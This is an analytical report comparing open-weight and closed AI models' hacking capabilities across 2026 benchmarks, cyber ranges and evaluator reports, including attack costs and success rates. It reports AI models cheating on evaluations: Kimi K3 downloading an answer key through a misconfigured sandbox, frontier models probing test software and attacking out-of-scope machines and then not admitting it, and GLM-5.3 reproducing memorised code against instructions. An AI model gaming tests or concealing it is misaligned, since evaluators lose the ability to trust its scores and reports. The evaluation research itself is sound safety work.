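A difference of two months between the two lags is too small to mean much, because CAISI's matches between open and closed models are sensitive to which tests it includes. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by about eight months overall and performed similarly to GPT-5, from August 2025. V4-Pro scored 800 on the overall scale, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times its odds of solving a given task. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4-Pro, and CAISI matched it to a closed model four months newer than GPT-5. Yet the two open models' scores differed by about two percentage points or less on each of the seven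 tests outside hacking that CAISI listed for both in July. Hacking results and changes in the set of tests probably explain much of GLM-5.2's better match.

Other evaluators use different tests and rules, and most find a shorter general lag than CAISI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies much the same rule as Raschka to the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI repeats a similar calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averages the results. The lag is four months under a lenient rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. It grows to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher. AISI relied on external data to estimate the general gap in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for a furniture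 test, in which models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA products.

| Skill | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best models of 2025 | 4–8 | AISI |
| General | Best models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
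| Furniture assembly | Models tested by September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models trail by about three to eight months on general benchmarks, and their lags in hacking fall within that range. GLM-5.2 was further behind in hacking than in general by the Artificial Analysis index, but not by CAISI's general measure. Epoch AI's figures of four months in general and six to seven in hacking are weak evidence of an extra lag in hacking, because they come from different models and dates and the stricter matching rule removes most of the difference. The furniture result is a useful check because nobody considers the skill dangerous. The best scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and the open-weight lag was about the same as in hacking.

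Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag between open-weight and closed models is probably too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The estimate also leaves out models without enough public results, which can include the strongest closed models.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

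The longer general lags that CAISI reports depend partly on tests that outsiders cannot check. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, look for faulty tasks or see whether its setup suits some models better than others. But the secrecy also protects the test from leakage. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description.

The choice of tests matters as much as their secrecy. DeepSeek's technical report put V4-Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI contrasted those results with benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include, on which V4-Pro did worse. Either side could have picked tests that favoured it, but CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. It also gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so hacking counted for only a fifth of DeepSeek's overall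 score.

The advance commitment guards against cherry-picking after the results are in, but it doesn't establish that the suite is a fair sample of useful skills. The suite also changes between assessments. Between its assessments of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2. It is reasonable to replace tests as models improve, but the changes make it harder to compare the lag from one assessment to the next.

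CAISI is not neutral either. Its official tasks include assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries, and it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Its charts compare American models with Chinese ones. For 2026 this is nearly a comparison of closed models with open ones, because the leading open-weight models were Chinese. Other evaluators' results partly support CAISI's. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own short hacking tasks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones in general capability by four to 14 months since 2023. The average was seven months, close to the eight CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

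The choice of comparator affected CAISI's findings on price more. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4-Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI justifies the comparison by saying that the two models are similar in capability, with overall scores of 749 and 800. But DeepSeek had claimed to match much larger American models, and the price filter removed the expensive ones, compared with which DeepSeek's savings would have been greatest.

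### Correlations across many models

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 12 models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most covered ordinary science, but 304 dealt with specific hazards. Ranking the models by those 304 questions alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

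The open-weight models stayed near the top on the hazard questions. DeepSeek V4-Pro moved into first place, ahead of GPT-5.5, although its lead of 1.3 percentage points was smaller than the standard error of 2.6. Kimi K3 fell from second place to fourth. A tie on general science therefore seems to carry over to hazardous science, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test. The evidence is stronger for chemistry than for biology, because 265 of the 304 questions were about chemistry.

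Older results suggest the same distinction between knowing and doing. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with general capability across the models of the time. For WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the correlation had a magnitude of about 0.9 overall and above 0.8 in each subject. For the exploit section of CybersecEval2, a set of hacking tests, the magnitude was only about 0.4 for base models and 0.5 for chat models. Models in 2024 were much weaker at hacking than those of 2026, so the correlation may have strengthened since.

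General benchmarks also correlate imperfectly with one another. Epoch AI compared 15 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. A correlation of about 0.7 between a hazard test and general tests would therefore be typical of tests in different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

Epoch AI warns that such correlations are higher when the models are years apart, because a much newer model is better at almost everything. This applies to the result from Jin and colleagues, whose 12 models ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 44% on the chemistry questions, to GPT-5.5, which scored almost 80%. A strong correlation over that range is little help in comparing two models released in the same summer.

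Kimi K3's strong results on general benchmarks did not carry over to attack tasks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). When AISI and CAISI tested it on attack tasks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone, so the size of that gap is less certain than for the other models it tested.

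## How far behind were open models on hacking up to July 2026?

AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by four to seven months on hacking. The four-month figure comes from short tasks, and the seven-month figure from a long attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched the same month, got further than any earlier open-weight model, but the best closed models were still well ahead.

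### Short hacking tasks

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out. AISI gave them the same 70 short tasks that older models had been tested on, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
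| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. Their results were similar at all four difficulty levels, so GLM-5.2 was not making up for failures on hard tasks with extra successes on easy ones. At the expert level, though, the comparison rests on only eight tasks.

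AISI matched V4-Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. That match is looser. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, placed V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On that reading V4-Pro trailed by five to eight months. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with the developers of both open-weight models.)

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. Closed models improved quickly up to February 2026, so open-weight models must have improved even faster to shorten the lag. The evidence that it shortened is only moderately strong, because AISI gives a range for 2025 but no scores for individual models, and the 2026 figures come from only two models.

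AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* can be used to express this lag as a difference in task length. AISI estimated how long each of its short tasks would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of them, and used these times to calculate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven.

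The true difference in July was probably larger, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both risen well above that trend in the spring. The short tasks are too easy to measure how much larger. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The tasks are still useful for finding which older closed model an open-weight model resembles.

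The limit of 2.5 million tokens also makes that gap look smaller than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from larger limits than older models do. With 50 million tokens per task, the length of tasks the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to about 14.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

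### The Last Ones

In the short tasks, a model has to find or exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, it has to complete 32 linked steps across four subnets (partly isolated sections of the network).

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro must therefore have trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test, outside the four-to-seven-month range that AISI gave as its main finding. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits open-weight models in general.

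AISI saw broadly the same results on its other ranges, though it treats all its ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also warns against applying any of these results to other fields.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it stalled at the eleventh. AISI could not tell whether it stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The answer matters for forecasting because a developer could fix poor persistence through general training on long tasks, whereas a lack of hacking skill might take more specialised training.

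Some indirect evidence suggests that persistence was at least part of the problem. AISI found that until late 2025, many models stopped making progress early in its hacking tests, however many tokens they had. They lost track of what they had already done, recovered poorly from failures and planned badly over long periods. From November 2025, the newest models began to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. GLM-5.2's stall resembles the earlier behaviour, but that doesn't rule out a lack of skill.

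The token limit probably did not cause the stall. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 had 100 million per run. But a less efficient model may need more than 30 million, and recent closed models were still improving when they reached the 100 million limit.

### The first tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. A week later, before the weights were public, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that they call preliminary. They ran only a few tests, including ExploitBench and The Last Ones, because of how the model was hosted. They compared K3 with leading American models but did not name them.

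On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2%. The American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 therefore reached about five of the 16 achievements per flaw, and the American models about 12.

The ability that matters most to an attacker is running any code they like on the target machine. K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it for 20 on average. GLM-5.2 did not achieve it either, according to The Decoder. Zero successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so K3 may occasionally be able to build such attacks. But the difference from the American models is far too large to be chance.

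K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% in the joint assessment. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment does not explain the change. If the second measurement was about as precise as the first, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50, so the testers may have changed the setup. The discrepancy is small compared with the 44-point gap between K3 and the American models, but it makes differences of a few points between the two reports uninformative.

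Larger differences between the reports are still meaningful. Mythos Preview, released on April 7, scored 57.2% in CAISI's earlier report, so closed models had passed K3's level at least three months before K3 launched. The two reports do not show how much earlier this happened.

AISI has run older closed models on The Last Ones, so K3's result there can be dated more precisely. The Decoder reported the average results for Opus 4.6 and for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

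| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Leading American models in the joint assessment | Not named | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best |

Opus 4.6 is the closest match to K3, so K3's lag is about five months. It may be slightly shorter, because K3 completed the attack once and Opus 4.6 never had. GLM-5.2's lag was longer, at almost seven months. K3 still finished an average of 11.5 steps behind the leading American models, because closed models made a jump in the spring, after Opus 4.6 came out.

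K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can do so, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because it draws on every run, including the failed ones.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the complete run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four closed models already available to the public had completed the same attack in earlier tests. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete it.

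### Could cheating have raised the scores?

In August, the security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had looked up the answers to one of the firm's tests of defensive skills. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. K3 downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and read the solution.

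This was a different test from the ones AISI and CAISI ran, but it raises the question of whether K3 earned its scores on those. ExploitBench is public and uses known flaws, so a model with internet access might find useful material online. K3 can't have copied complete attacks, though, because it never managed to run its own code on the target.

Closed models try to cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to search records of hacking tests for attempts to break the rules. It found attempts by every model it examined, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task, or probed the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones.

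AISI says its staff read the records before it publishes any capability results, and that it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published. This makes its scores for The Last Ones more trustworthy than scores from tests that nobody has checked. However, a reviewer can still miss a shortcut, and models often did not admit to cheating when AISI asked.

Undetected cheating would make the gap look too small if K3 did it and too large if closed models did. The evidence doesn't show which is more common. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected one evaluation of the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

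### Why long attacks separate the models

Tests by Irregular, a security company that has also worked with AISI, support AISI's finding that open-weight models do relatively better on short tasks than on long attacks. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on its own hardware and used three sets of tests. Atomic Tasks are limited technical problems, CyScenarioBench consists of attacks with many stages, and in FrontierCyber, models look for new weaknesses in real systems.

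GLM-5.2 did best on the limited problems. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it was skilled at reverse engineering, cryptography and building custom attacks. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench or FrontierCyber, although in CyScenarioBench it often completed the first stage of an attack before failing later. Irregular judged it about as skilled overall as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. Those three closed models were also better at completing the attacks in CyScenarioBench.

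K3 was more persistent. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in the company's tests. It kept track of the attack across several systems and recovered from repeated setbacks. Closed models had first solved challenges from this set in early 2026, so K3 followed within roughly half a year. A first success shows little about reliability, though, and Irregular does not give the success rates needed to measure how far behind K3 was on that. K3 also solved nothing in FrontierCyber.

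Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with basic security knowledge than with reliability over long periods. If a model has the same chance of success at every step and one failure ends the attack, a small difference in that chance can greatly change how likely the model is to complete a long attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 3 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
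|---|---|---|
| 93% | 80% | 10% |
| 98.7% | 96% | 66% |

The two models differ by less than six percentage points on a single step, but the better one completes the long attack almost seven times as often. Over 32 steps, its success rate is close to that of the best American models on The Last Ones, and the weaker model's rate is close to K3's. This is only an illustration, because the real steps vary in difficulty and models can often try again after a mistake. But it shows that models can differ widely on long attacks without differing widely in any particular hacking skill.

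Reliability may not explain the whole gap. K3 was also a long way behind on ExploitBench, where the model attacks a single program and does not have to move through a network. A full browser attack involves several stages that depend on one another, so poor reliability could account for part of the difference. But K3 produced no complete attack in 41 tries, so it may also have lacked some of the specialised skill. A task limited to one program can still be very hard, and the gap is smallest on tasks that are both short and fairly easy.

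Even the best closed models are unreliable at longer attacks in more realistic networks. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total and tested six systems on them. Some networks had active defences or honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder). The best system was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Starting from a foothold inside the network, it completed 31.7% of the tasks, or 46.3% with more detailed hints. The systems often failed partway through a chain of steps, set off honeypots and left signs that a defender could notice.

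K3's lower reliability protects some targets more than others. An attacker can run an open-weight model as many times as they can afford. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, seven attempts would give about an even chance of at least one complete attack, and 22 would give about 90%. On a neglected network, where nobody notices failed attempts, low reliability mostly adds to the attacker's costs. On a monitored network, an early failure can alert the defenders, who may block the attacker before the next attempt. The Last Ones has no defenders, so it doesn't measure how well open or closed models would do on a monitored network.

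## Have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro closed the gap on hacking?

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not close the gap, but they brought open-weight models to a level of hacking skill that closed models had first reached in spring 2026. On most tests, they were roughly four to seven months behind closed models. By December, OpenAI's newest closed models could break into a simulated network that Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to break into on every attempt.

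### GLM-5.3 and browser attacks

In July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could turn any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choosing. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, did so for seven. Japan's AI Safety Institute (not the UK's AISI) published this result on October 30. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the institute generally gave each model one attempt per flaw and a limit of 300 messages.

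| Model | Release | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top tier | Flaws on which it reached the top three of five tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The top tier includes attacks that only control which instruction the program runs next, and GLM-5.3's eighth success was of this kind.

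In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 had looked worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. It scored 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2 in the same conditions. GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so any attacks it had written for them earned nothing. The institute then changed its software to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, keep new reasoning in the record of the task, and explicitly switch on the reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3 submitted something for every flaw. The institute made the three changes together and could not tell how much each contributed. The same weights had scored 4% in one setup and 52% in another.

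Opus 4.8 was not rerun, so its score of 5.22 points, or 32.6%, comes from the institute's earlier tests. CAISI measured it at 38.1% in July, and GLM-5.3's 52.1% is 14 percentage points above even that. GLM-5.2's corrected score of 21.0% is almost the same as the 21.4% CAISI found, which suggests that results from the two setups are roughly comparable. If so, GLM-5.3 falls between two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2%, which makes its lag on this test about four months.

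CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points out of 16, and Z.ai's was about 8.7. CAISI gave the model three tries at each flaw and counted the best, which raises the average, so its figure is compatible with the Japanese one. CAISI's figure is also slightly above the 9.2 points it reported for Mythos Preview in July, but this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up unless Mythos Preview also had three tries at each flaw.

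The leading closed models of the summer were further ahead. In their July tests of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models used an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code on the target, compared with 7 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 32%, below the closed models' 49%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

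Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think GLM-5.3 is. In their September paper for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues presented the model as an example of advanced hacking skill spreading. CAISI's score supports that description for exploit development, though CAISI has its own interest in American leadership. The Japanese institute has less at stake, which makes its result useful here. On October 2, after testing GLM-5.2, it had reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3's score does not fit that conclusion.

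The attacks were also cheap. Working through all 41 flaws took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. This produced seven complete attacks, at about $97 each including the cost of the failed attempts.

A complete attack in ExploitBench would not be enough to break into someone's computer. The test runs the browser's JavaScript engine, V8, on its own, whereas a real browser confines the attacker's code in a sandbox that the attacker would also have to escape. The flaws are also already known, so GLM-5.3 may have seen published analyses, patches or even finished attacks during training. 日本時事新聞 notes that the scores cannot distinguish recall from skill. That distinction hardly matters to an attacker targeting people who have not updated their browsers, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the model could exploit a flaw that nobody has written about.

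### GLM-5.3 on longer attacks

Irregular, the security company that had tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. The scenarios draw on real incidents, and the model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

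In the three completed scenarios, GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services. It built alternative connections through the simulated network, coordinated work on several machines and operated remote desktops automatically. It also wrote its own scripts to extract the target data and fixed them when they broke.

GLM-5.3 still had no success on ten of the 13 scenarios. Even if it had succeeded on every attempt at the other three, its average success rate would have been only 23%, and the true figure is probably lower. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that was out by July, and 59% for the later GPT-6 Astra. If Irregular used the same scenarios throughout, GLM-5.3 was at best slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol and far behind GPT-6 Astra.

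Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 followed eight months later. Eight months is an upper estimate of the lag, because GLM-5.3 may have got further than GPT-5.2.

Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two. GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by six to seven months on Epoch's Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. That puts it roughly level with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On ExploitBench alone, it looks two or three months closer to the frontier.

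There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments. Such training may help more with building attacks on a single program than with the rest of hacking, which would mean that GLM-5.3's skill is uneven. The scores may also be unreliable, because Epoch AI takes many of them from other organisations, and the Japanese institute's first run shows that a poor setup can badly underrate GLM-5.3. In that case, the model's lag would be shorter than Epoch AI's figure. The published results do not show which reason matters more.

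### Memorised code and broken rules

In one set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently been trained on many of these programs. It could reconstruct the original code from memory and compare it with the altered version to find the changes. Irregular used an AI agent to help review the records of successful runs and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them.

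That figure overstates how much the model depended on memory. In some runs the remembered code gave it an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Using memory did not break the tests' rules, but the tests were meant to measure whether a model can discover a flaw. A model that remembers the original code has in effect seen the answer. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is stored in the model's weights.

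In a separate set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by getting around a condition the task depends on.

The violations happened outside CyScenarioBench, so they do not cast direct doubt on the three completed attacks. A simulated network built for a private test is also much harder for a model to memorise than a popular open-source program. But the violations make other scores harder to interpret, especially on public tests that use known flaws in well-known software, such as ExploitBench, which uses the open-source V8 engine. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the gap between open and closed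 models look smaller or larger.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges

By autumn, AISI needed harder tests than The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April and Kimi K3 in July. It built new ranges with better security and tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three of them. In its December 8 report, AISI found the two comparable and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the test designs and results.

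| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and cryptographically signed traffic | 3 complete attacks in 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | 2 in 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords and one vulnerable website to aim at; machines have their updates and accounts have fewer privileges | 1 in 10 | None; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
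| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted attack path | 0 in 12 | 0 in 12 |

Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro worked in the same software setup, with no internet access and the hacking tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi through a programming interface in the form Moonshot had released. Refusals could have lowered Kimi's results, but it refused nothing, so the comparison is one of skill on both sides. An attacker would not have had to overcome any resistance from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro in these network tests.

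The tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than the word "comparable" may suggest. If each model had ten runs, one that completes a range 20% of the time would match or beat one that completes it 40% of the time in more than one comparison in five. The average step is more informative, and it was also almost the same for both models on Doing Life. On Zero Energy the tie means little, because both models scored zero and a much weaker model would have done the same.

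The lag of about four and a half months is based on a match with one closed model, Mythos 5, so the true lag could be longer or shorter. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on these ranges, closed models had reached this level by April, and the lag would be more than six months. If a closed model from later in the summer would also have done no better than Kimi, the lag would be shorter.

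A successful Kimi run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one complete attack would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may well cost more, because a stalled model can keep going until it reaches the 200-million-token limit.

Kimi reached this level even though Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported at Kimi's launch. AISI did not test exploit development, where GLM-5.3 made its largest gains, so these results do not show which of the two is better at hacking overall.

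Like The Last Ones, the new ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers built an attack path into both versions of Doing Life, and none of the three ranges includes cloud services, which most companies now use. Kimi's results therefore show that it can get past antivirus and standard precautions when a weakness exists and nobody is monitoring the network.

### The closed frontier in December

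A week before AISI published its results for Kimi, it reported that two closed OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards in all three models.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They followed good security practice throughout and did not plant a way in, and a security review found no known route to compromise. A model therefore has to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. AISI expected the range to remain unsolved for some time.

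| Model | Type | Complete attacks on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 12 of 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 0 of 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 0 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, not much more than one of Kimi's successful runs on a far easier network. Kimi failed all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as about 22%, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, so its rate could be as low as 78%. The difference on this range between the best closed model and the best open-weight model AISI tested is therefore very large, even allowing for chance.

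Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which could explain some of that difference. If the runs with Kimi and Mythos 5 did not contain the same error, the comparison favored GPT-6.2 Astra. A head start alone is unlikely to explain a perfect record over a whole attack, but it makes the result weaker evidence of performance on a network configured as the designers intended.

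Irregular's tests, which do not depend on AISI's setup, also show a jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, models search for new weaknesses in real systems, and Kimi K3 had solved none of the challenges. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither closed model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". The jump between the two models was much larger on Zero Energy than on most of Irregular's challenges.

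### How a steady lag can deliver a higher level

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of four and a half months is within the four-to-seven-month range AISI gave in July, and in December AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The capabilities of open-weight models have changed a great deal in the meantime.

Open-weight models can improve sharply at hacking while staying the same number of months behind, because closed models do not improve at a steady rate. GLM-5.2, released in June, had roughly the hacking skill of closed models from February, none of which had completed The Last Ones. Between February and June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen on long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched a closed model from June. The lag was about four months both times, but only Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model released after those jumps.

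| Level of skill | Closed model | Open-weight model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | Kimi K3, July 16 | 3.3 |
| Scoring above 50% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | GLM-5.3, August 14 | 4.2 |
| Completing Doing Life in some runs | Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 23–24 | 4.5 |
| Solving Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | None so far | |

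The first row understates the gap, because Kimi K3's average result on The Last Ones was closer to that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The second row does not count the additional two weeks or so before Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat the spring jumps or fall further behind. On ExploitBench, they quickly repeated them. Based on the Japanese scores, GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 by about 245 points on CAISI's scale in two months, compared with Mythos Preview's 276-point lead over GLM-5.2. The conversion is rough because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, but it shows that an open-weight developer made most of the same leap in a single release.

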